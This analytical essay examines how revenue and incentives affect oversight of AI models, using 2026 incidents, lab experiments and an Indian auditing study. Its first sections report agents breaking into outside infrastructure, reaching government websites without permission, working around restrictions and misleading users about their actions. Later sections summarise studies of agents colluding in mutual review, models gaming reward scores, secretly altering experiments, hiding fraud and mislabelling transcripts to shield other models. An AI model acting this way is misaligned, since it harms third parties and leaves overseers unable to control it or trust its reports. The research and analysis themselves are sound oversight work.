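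So OpenAI locked away the internal model, which earned nothing from customers, and kept selling the other, as we would expect if it were protecting revenue. But there was also a safety case for treating them differently. The internal model had done most of the damage, and both models had been running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. When OpenAI later tested a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, its tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI published this result five weeks after it disclosed the attack, so it may not have had it when it first decided to keep selling. Either concern would explain what OpenAI did, and to tell them apart we would need to see how it responds to an attack led by a best-selling model.

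The missed warning looks more like Barings, where each manager assumed someone else was watching. OpenAI found that its monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it hadn't been running that monitoring on these tests. Cost is a possible reason, because the stricter controls it later introduced use a lot of computing power. OpenAI blames gaps in its coverage and in how staff passed on concerns. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, a safety employee who left the company, blames a habit of fixing problems only once they appear. He also thought the pace of work made it nearly impossible to change this from inside.

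### OpenAI's pauses and its delayed release

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI had also concluded that its unreleased model Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that level.

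Outside experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, at most a few hours of OpenAI's revenue. The delay to research probably cost much more. OpenAI also expected the new controls to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. OpenAI said it restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

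Researchers' concern about the risk explains these pauses better than revenue or competition, which both gave OpenAI a reason to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the attack had changed how AI companies think about building larger models safely. OpenAI's earlier commitment may also have helped, since the company wrote it before knowing which model would reach the threshold or what a pause would cost.

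But work on customer products continued throughout, so OpenAI did not lose sales from a model already on the market, which was the main cost in the worked example. The pause delayed revenue that the company still expected to earn. OpenAI later launched GPT-6 Astra and told investors that the launch had sped up its growth, according to Reuters reporting summarised by The Paypers.

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after it disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. The following week it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, the model kept going beyond what users had asked for in the company's tests, sometimes without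 permission, and misled them more than GPT-6 did about what it had done.

The delay is the best evidence that OpenAI will give up some revenue for safety. The company had planned to release the model as soon as October, it was raising money at the time, and the faults could have gone unnoticed for a while. But it still had GPT-6 to sell, so it gave up only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought in. It also announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a cautious decision was good publicity. And customers dislike a model that lies about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the faults before release.

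Investors did not obviously punish OpenAI for any of this. *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that the company had hoped for about $1.4 trillion, but attributes the shortfall to doubts about spending on AI infrastructure. The new valuation was still almost 47% higher than in March. A short pause may cost a developer less than its staff fear, at least if it has another strong model to sell.

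### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pausing development if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with published goals that the company grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The post points out that the commitment was in force when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, but not when they valued it at $380 billion. It adds that a timeline can't prove what anyone intended.

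The change had no direct cost and removed a possible future one, because a binding promise becomes expensive only when a model crosses the line it sets. A company that expected to cross that line soon, with far more revenue at stake than in 2023, had a clear financial reason to want more flexibility.

Anthropic's case rests on competition. It warns in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to companies without them, and Zvi concludes from this that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Even the *Longitudinal review* on Anthropic Lies, an anonymous and hostile website, describes the new policy as making some delays depend more on what competitors do, and says the change is not proof of bad faith. If a less careful company would take the lead, a pause by Anthropic alone might do little for safety. This is the case in the worked example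 where withdrawal removes only part of the risk.

This argument is hard to separate from a financial motive, because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses sales. It should become possible to tell the two motives apart if the rivals stop. A company worried only about being overtaken by less careful developers would be willing to stop as well, while one worried about revenue would be tempted to use the time to get ahead.

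In August, after OpenAI had paused, Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's decision to continue after OpenAI paused counts a little against the idea that only competition kept it going. But OpenAI's pause was short and partial, other competitors carried on, and Anthropic may sincerely have thought its own models were under better control. In September the heads of four leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed that they needed to slow down. Anthropic's behaviour if the others do slow down will be better evidence.

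Anthropic has accepted some delays since February. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and a manager called the approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the harm minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

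The suspension makes the tests less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how its models behave online, but it has almost no effect on sales. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would also have been very expensive six weeks before a public offering, so a company that cared only about its share price might have done the same. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic responds to a known problem when the remedy costs little money.

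### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

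OpenAI had a financial reason to control what outsiders learned, because it was trying to secure investors before Anthropic's offering. But every AI company has secrets it can legitimately protect, and OpenAI had recently given METR considerable access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face attack. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. OpenAI is therefore less likely to have objected to all frank contact with METR, though it could still have objected to these particular messages.

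Nobody has shown that the three researchers' messages threatened a product or a sale, so money is only a possible explanation. A real breach of the rules and a disagreement about what the job allowed are at least as plausible. An independent reader would have to compare the messages with OpenAI's policy, and with how the company treated similar messages that contained no bad news, to judge between these explanations.

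The dismissals could weaken oversight whatever their cause. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the matter had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If colleagues now think that talking to an evaluator could end their careers, they have more to lose by reporting a problem, which makes B larger for them. Staff who would also forfeit unvested shares have even more to lose.

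### Fears about profit, and staff who would give up their shares

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that executives will put profits before safety. Many also no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers have struggled to control these models in tests, and some models hide their reasoning or give a misleading version of it. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models.

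These people know the models and the executives better than outsiders do, but their fear about a future decision isn't evidence that the companies have already made one like it. The companies said they had so far not released the models they were most worried about. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

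Some employees say that their shares don't influence them. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote of being willing to "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. This is probably sincere, and it shows that a large shareholding doesn't determine what a person thinks. But nobody had offered Thomas that trade. Choices at work are smaller and less clear, such as whether to delay a release by two weeks because of an ambiguous test result. A financial interest could influence those choices without anyone noticing.

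Resignation is better evidence, because the person who resigns gives something up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over fears that AI companies were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. If the people who worry most about safety leave, those who remain will on average be more comfortable with continuing, even if none of them cares about money.

Growth has a similar effect. Anthropic began as a small group of safety researchers and now has more than 5,000 employees. Former employees and others cited in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading to nearer $1 trillion nine days later. When a share price moves that much anyway, employees can't easily tell how much a cautious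 decision would cost them.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Staff at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their most capable models and use them only internally. This would keep a dangerous model away from customers who might misuse it. The company would also lose the revenue from selling the model, and would have no paying users to campaign for its return, as some did for GPT-4o.

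The people who oversee the model would still benefit from its help with research. Suppose the developer in the worked example keeps its model internal. Suspending it for 30 days would cost nothing in sales but would delay the next model by a month, which the company values at $2 billion. If a disaster would still cost the company $30 billion, its threshold for suspending the model would fall only from 10% to about 7%. A company that relied more heavily on AI for its research could have a higher threshold than before.

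Researchers also gain personally from a highly capable internal model. When one of OpenAI's unreleased models produced a solution to a famous mathematical problem in September, the company's researchers excitedly phoned each other and celebrated on Slack, according to the Hindustan Times. A researcher who wants to be part of the next discovery has a reason to keep the model running, even if the company never sells it.

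The July attack shows that a model can do serious harm without going on sale. OpenAI had never intended to release the research model that led the attack, and had applied fewer safeguards to its internal tests than to its products. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Neither company could easily afford to keep every new model to itself. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models and must keep paying for computing. A developer would more likely use the internal model to build weaker ones it could sell, or sell products that give customers limited access to it. Either way, the internal model would be earning money, and suspending it would interrupt sales.

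Fewer outsiders would also be able to notice a fault. In July Hugging Face's security team detected and contained the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's research and had good reason to report the intrusion. If an internal model misbehaves without affecting anyone else's systems, the only people who see it may be researchers whose work depends on the model.

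## Experiments with language models that trade favours or raise sales

When a company keeps a model in use, outsiders can rarely tell whether the company is protecting its revenue or trusts its tests. In a laboratory, researchers can change one incentive and leave everything else alone. They have tested two parts of the mechanism this way: whether language models exchange favours for leniency, and whether training a model to raise a valued metric also makes it behave worse. The evidence on the second is stronger, though still mixed. Software plays the overseer in all of these experiments, so they can't show what a person who stood to earn a bonus would do.

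### Corruption in simulated governments

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave language models the roles of government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament. Each agent had its own goals and powers and wrote out its actions, and a game master program decided what happened next. The researchers compared three authority structures, labelled communist, socialist and federal. These are stylised and don't describe real countries. Each has 21 to 28 institutions, and they differ in how concentrated power is and who checks it.

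A separate model then judged the transcripts, which were split into 28,112 segments. A run counted as showing "core corruption" if the judge confidently flagged at least one segment in any of eight categories, including bribery, extortion, theft and fraud.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10% (1 of 10 runs) | 0% (0 of 10) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| GPT-5-mini | 75% (6 of 8) | 30% (3 of 10) | 42% (5 of 12) |
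| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% (10 of 10) | 100% (10 of 10) | 100% (10 of 10) |

Claude's gap between zero and six runs in ten is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap between zero and one easily could be. Even the 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The ranking of the structures also varies by model, with GPT-5-mini doing worst under the communist structure and Claude under the federal one.

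Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru don't report how often the category was bribery, so Claude's 60% could include many bribes or none. In one of their examples of bribery, smugglers pay off transport officers, which an agent may have described rather than done. So the figures can't show how often one institution offered another a benefit for leniency.

Human annotators checked 200 segments and agreed with 82% of the judge's flags, which is reasonable for single segments. But runs average about 156 segments, and one false alarm can mark a whole run as corrupt. Models that write more text give the judge more chances to flag something, so the corruption rates may partly reflect the length of the output. The researchers say that light safeguards helped in some settings, but they had not yet run their planned comparison of agents with and without a charter forbidding bribes.

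### Payments to an inspector

The board game Sheriff of Nottingham tests bribery more directly. It is one of 22 games that ten models played against one another in *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026). Merchants bring goods to market in closed bags, and an inspector decides which bags to open. A merchant can offer the inspector money to let a bag through, which is the simplest form of conditional benefit.

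Across 1,620 bags, the inspectors opened 53% of those that came with a bribe and 55% of the others, even though 85% of the bribed bags held contraband, against 29% of the rest. An inspector who wanted to catch smugglers should have treated an offer as a warning and opened far more of those bags. The totals fit two explanations. The bribes may have made the models lenient enough to cancel out the suspicion the offers should have caused, or the models may have ignored the offers and opened about half the bags regardless.

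The rules of the game allow bribes, so a model's willingness to pay one is weak evidence of how it would treat a real supervisor. The models that He and colleagues tested were also small or fairly old. The smallest ranked last overall but first at this game, which suggests that winning it took little skill.

### Agents that approve each other's work

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's programming work. An agent may accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete record of what the partner did. The record runs to at least 2,000 characters, but messages can't exceed 200, so an agent that obeys the rule has to reject everything. But the reward favours acceptance, because an agent earns 10 points for judging its partner's work correctly and another 10 when its partner judges its work correctly. Cahyono calls an episode collusive when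 both agents accept anyway. Shi and colleagues, who designed the game, had found such collusion in 94% of runs across ten models.

Each agent oversees the other, and each usually gains from the other's leniency. This resembles an exchange of favours, although only 9 of Cahyono's 45 pairs began with an explicit agreement. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted, with 15 pairs for each model.

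| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each breach costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Each breach costs 10 points, and an audit message names it | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

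Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude at all. So the reward started the collusion, but the agents' memory of it was enough to keep it going. When one agent was replaced while the reward was off, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward on, newcomers learned to accept unverified work too. If people behave similarly, lenient habits may persist after a company abolishes a harmful bonus.

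But this game measures an unusual kind of leniency. Following the rule would have meant rejecting everything, and Cahyono considers the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation. Once the agents could send complete records, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty. The persistence may also depend on the task. In a small trial with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after learning that the reward had stopped.

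A side experiment with GPT-6-Luna comes closest to testing whether agents trade leniency for favours. Cahyono reversed one agent's answer to make it wrong, and had that agent admit that some of its tests had failed. The agent then reminded its partner that it had accepted the partner's last piece of work, and asked the partner to do the same in return. Agents that had been colluding accepted the wrong work in 2 of 27 cases, and agents with no shared history in none of 27. In another test, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the full record. The partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly said "no", but colluding agents never lied in 60 answers.

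These agents ignored a rule they couldn't satisfy, but they rarely approved work they had reason to think was wrong, and they didn't cover for each other. This is modest evidence against the idea that models readily trade favours. It comes from one model and ten saved histories, and with only 2 cases in 27, the true rate could still be one in five.

Models can also reach a profitable arrangement without asking for anything. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 models set prices for competing sellers and tended towards tacit collusion even when their instructions forbade it. The victims are customers, and no overseer takes part. But an investigator who looked only for an explicit bargain would have missed the collusion, and unconditional benefits to overseers are hard to detect for the same reason.

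### Sales, votes and attention

An overseer who protects a model for its good results does little harm if the model doesn't also misbehave. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether good results and misconduct occur together. Batu El and James Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

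The table shows the results of this variant. Success is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the share of texts that another model, GPT-4o, classified as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Success after training | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
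|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled. One post raised the death toll of a real bombing from 78 to 80. On the same task, Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation, so greater success doesn't always bring more deception.

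The paper's headline makes the sales results look stronger than they are, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by about 6%. The absolute numbers are also small. Across 1,024 test products, Qwen's increase from 0.9% to 1.3% amounts to about four more misleading pitches, which could be chance, and came with almost no extra sales.

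In one check, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to people as well as to simulated buyers.

A sales manager overseeing the model would see more orders, but she would see the false claims only if someone compared the pitches with the products. Like the users who rated GPT-4o, the simulated readers rewarded what they liked without checking it. El and Zou didn't test whether anyone who noticed the false claims would have tolerated them for the sake of the sales.

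### The evaluator's preferences decide the misconduct

Training a model on a score can teach it quite different faults, depending on what the score rewards. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats a model in training as a firm and the program that scores its answers as its regulator. The regulator was a small reward model, which predicts the answers a better evaluator would prefer. Two larger reward models stood in for true quality.

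Wang and colleagues measured how much of a rise in the regulator's score had no basis in quality:

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in true quality ÷ gain in score).

If the score rises by 1 and true quality by 0.59, the unsupported share is 41%. After training, this share ranged from 41% to 66% across four pairings of model and regulator. True quality mostly levelled off rather than fell, but anyone who watched only the score would have kept reporting progress.

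The researchers then asked the trained models about 300 things that don't exist, including studies, laws and companies. One regulator gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented facts in 97–100% of cases, up from 83–95% before. The other regulator rewarded signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained against it invented facts in only 17–30% of cases, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered.

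Sycophancy did not grow under either regulator. Neither penalised answers that repeated a user's mistake, but neither gave them extra reward. Training on an imperfect score increased flattery only if the score rewarded flattery, as thumbs-up ratings may well do, which qualifies the simplest lesson from the GPT-4o update. A company that chooses a favourable metric therefore also chooses, often unknowingly, which faults its model will develop.

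Using a more capable regulator helped more than using one unrelated to the firm. Regulators built from the same base model as the firm scored its answers slightly higher, but this advantage didn't grow with training. When the researchers simply picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the unsupported share fell from 42% with regulators trained on 5,000 examples to 17% with regulators trained on 80,000.

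### Frequent checks and rare ones

Wang and colleagues also tested audits. When an answer was audited, the better evaluators' score replaced the regulator's, and the model incurred a fine if the regulator's score had been far too high. They tried a 2% chance of an audit with a fine rate of 50, a 5% chance with a rate of 20, and a 20% chance with a rate of 5. The expected fine is the same in each case because the chance multiplied by the rate is always 1.

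In the economic model, these schemes should work equally well, because the chance of discovery, q, and the penalty, F, enter the condition s + qF ≥ B only as a product. In the experiment, frequent mild audits worked better. Two judge models chose the trained model's answers over its earlier ones in 71.4% of comparisons with 20% audits, 67.2% with 2% audits and 66.6% with none.

The likely reason has more to do with how training works than with deterrence. When large fines are rare, a few punished answers dominate the adjustments to the model, and it learns less from everything else. Frequent audits also give the model more scores from the better evaluators. Replacing the score without a fine helped only a little at 5%, but the researchers didn't repeat this check at 20%, so better scores could explain more of the advantage there. A human manager weighing a bonus against the risk of dismissal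 doesn't learn through such adjustments.

Wang and colleagues also tried audits that targeted suspiciously high scores. Per audit, these were about as effective as random ones, but their number was harder to predict because the model's answers changed and triggered more audits than planned. There was also weak evidence that the model learned to keep its scores just below the level that triggered an audit. All the audit results come from one pair of small models, with three training runs for each scheme described here.

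### What a deliberate search for misconduct found

Lynch and colleagues tested the most capable models in these studies. They looked for serious misconduct by simulating workplaces and refining the scenarios until a model misbehaved. They found models that sabotaged research, helped conceal fraud, mislabelled other models' behaviour and coached an employee to leak information. None of the cases they describe involves a model offering a person a benefit in return for leniency.

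The closest example comes from a scenario at a fictional version of Anthropic, where Claude Opus 4.5 believed that managers were publishing a misleading safety result. After the managers told it to drop the matter, it promised a hesitant junior employee every document it had if she decided to act. It offered help in exchange for disclosure, which is almost the reverse of buying silence. Another simulation involved coercion on a user's behalf. The user wanted a board member's vote, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a veiled threat based on the member's confidential personnel file.

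In the research scenario, models that defied the people in charge usually did so openly, blocking or changing a training experiment without permission and then telling the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid what it had done, in one run. Gemini's conduct fits the argument that a capable AI would rather deceive an overseer than reveal its aims by making an offer, but the other models' openness does not. Several models also changed company records when a founder asked for help hiding a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

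Lynch and colleagues built no scenario to test for bribery, so its absence from their results is weak evidence that models don't bribe. They searched for striking failures, tailored some details to particular models and used another model to classify most outcomes. Some models also wrote that the situation might be a test. The reported rates therefore don't measure how common these failures are in real use.

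One of their experiments shows that an AI overseer can be lenient without being offered anything in return. They gave models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to judge whether it had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 attempts. When told that the opposite label would be used that way, it gave the wrong label in 3%.

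So an AI overseer may have a stake in what happens to other models, and a company that looks only for rewards passing between the two systems would miss it. The researchers picked refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, so the lower error rates of other companies' models don't show that those models would be impartial on every subject.

### The missing experiment with human overseers

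None of these studies puts a real person in charge of a model that can benefit that person. The buyers in El and Zou's check had nothing to report. The people in the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues instructed a machine but had no duty to report what it did.

A suitable experiment would pay people to supervise an agent and show them all the same clear breach, such as the agent using another team's private data in a way that harms that team. Some supervisors would receive fixed pay, and others a bonus that grew with the agent's output. If fewer people in the bonus group reported the breach, the bonus would have weakened oversight. To separate the effect of a bargain from that of an unconditional benefit, a third group could earn the same bonus but also receive a message from the agent offering to keep its output high in return for silence.

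The experiment would have to distinguish people who missed the breach from those who saw it and said nothing. The software could record who opened the relevant entry, and supervisors could answer questions about it after they had been paid. The experiment should also vary whether the agent's good results depend on the breach. If they don't, a supervisor would lose little by reporting it, so the bonus should have less effect on whether they do.

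Such a study could test the inequality directly. Suppose that reporting costs a supervisor a $10 bonus but earns a $3 reward, and that silence carries a 20% chance of a $20 fine. Then s + qF is $7, which is less than B, so the supervisor is better off staying silent. Raising the reward to $6 would make the two sides equal. If money were the main consideration, reports should become much more common around that point. Comparing a 10% chance of a $40 fine with a 40% chance of a $10 fine would show whether people also respond better to frequent checks with small fines.

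The groups would need to be much larger than most of the samples above. If 60% of people on fixed pay reported the breach and 50% of those with a bonus did, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would probably miss it with 20 in each.

The agent in these comparisons should follow a script, so that every supervisor sees the same conduct. A separate experiment could test whether a real model would make an offer. Researchers could give a model a task that suspension would interrupt, let it write freely to its supervisor, and count how often it proposed an exchange. They would have to test several models and vary how much each could offer, because they can't tell whether a model would trade benefits for cooperation if it has none to give.

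Even a well-designed laboratory study would involve small sums and brief relationships. Someone who turns down $10 from a stranger's software might still protect a $20,000 bonus and a system they have relied on for a year. Evidence about stakes of that size has to come from real jobs, such as those of auditors whose income depends on the firms they inspect.

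## Auditors in Gujarat: what changed when firms stopped choosing and paying them

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors measuring pollution at industrial plants, then checked the audit reports and the pollution itself. The experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), did not involve AI, but it is the best available test of a defence against benefits that make overseers lenient.

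### How the old audits worked

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. Auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The formal rules were strict. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on the result, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

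The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to act on. Manufacturers went to court to have the audits abolished because nobody used them. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the High Court ruled in 2010 that the audits would stay and that the regulator had to follow up on them.

Much of the auditors' benefit was conditional, since they could lose the fee or the next contract by reporting honestly. Acemoglu's auditor was in a similar position and stayed quiet to keep her future fees.

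### Four changes at once

The experiment included 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system (the treatment group) and left the other 240 under the old one (the control group). The new system covered the audit years 2009 and 2010.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treatment group, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the probability of a repeat check but not which plants the colleges would visit.

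In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some control plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

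### False reports of compliance

Under the old system, auditors often underreported airborne dust. They placed 73% of control plants just under the legal limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but repeat checks found only 19% in that range. The checks found 59% of plants above the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat checks found it. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. The table shows this result and the effects on pollution, with confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors. A standard deviation here measures how widely a pollutant's readings vary.

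| Outcome | Effect of the new system | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance | 23 points lower | 16 to 31 points lower |
| Pollution, all pollutants | 0.21 standard deviations lower | 0.02 to 0.41 lower |
| Water pollution | 0.30 standard deviations lower | 0.61 lower to 0.01 higher |
| Air pollution | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.16 lower to 0.06 higher |
| Readings within the legal limit | 3 points higher | 3 points lower to 8 points higher |

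Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported that 39% of plants were just under the dust limit, but the repeat checks found only 14% in that range.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, firms that worked under both reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from hiring more honest people. A smaller comparison of the same firms against the repeat checks found a difference in the same direction, but chance could explain it.

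About three plants in ten filed no audit report in a given year, so the results on accuracy cover only the rest. The two groups filed at similar rates, and adjusting for differences between plants that filed and those that didn't left the main result almost unchanged.

### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants, including those that had filed no report. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, describes the result as a 28% reduction in emissions.

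The evidence that plants cut pollution is weaker than the evidence that auditors reported more honestly. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimated reduction in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants also had high readings at other times.

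The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against plants polluting at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its actions against plants at up to 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was willing to act on them.

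### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors had received only a higher fee, they could have kept the money or returned some of it to the plant. If they had faced only repeat checks, they would still have needed the plant to rehire them. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

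In the condition for collusion-proof oversight, random assignment and central payment reduce B, the amount the auditor loses by reporting honestly. Repeat checks raise q, the chance of discovery, and pay for accuracy increases the reward s.

When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. This is indirect evidence that the bonus helped, but all of these plants entered the bonus scheme at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed.

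The higher flat fee probably mattered less. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice under the old system, but the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor who switched to honest work therefore often made less profit than before.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges could have begun to collude with the auditors if it had gone on. A company that relies on repeat checks would need to rotate the people who do them.

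Gujarat adopted much of the system in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the state's guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment but leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. If those guidelines let plants negotiate the fee, auditors could again have a reason to please them.

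### Rewards that a briber can't predict

A polluter that knows an inspector's pay and the chance of a repeat check can work out how large a bribe she would accept. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) propose randomly varying inspectors' rewards for honesty and telling only the inspector how large hers is, so that the polluter has to guess what to offer.

Suppose a plant would save $20,000 by dumping its waste illegally, and prosecution would cost it $50,000. An inspector always sees the dumping. If she hides it, there is a 20% chance that her employer will find out and she will lose her bonus. If her bonus is $100,000, she loses $20,000 on average by hiding the evidence, so she will only accept a bribe of more than $20,000. The table compares three ways of setting the bonus.

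| Bonus scheme | Average cost per inspector | Bribe needed to win over every inspector | Plant's best result from dumping |
|---|---|---|---|
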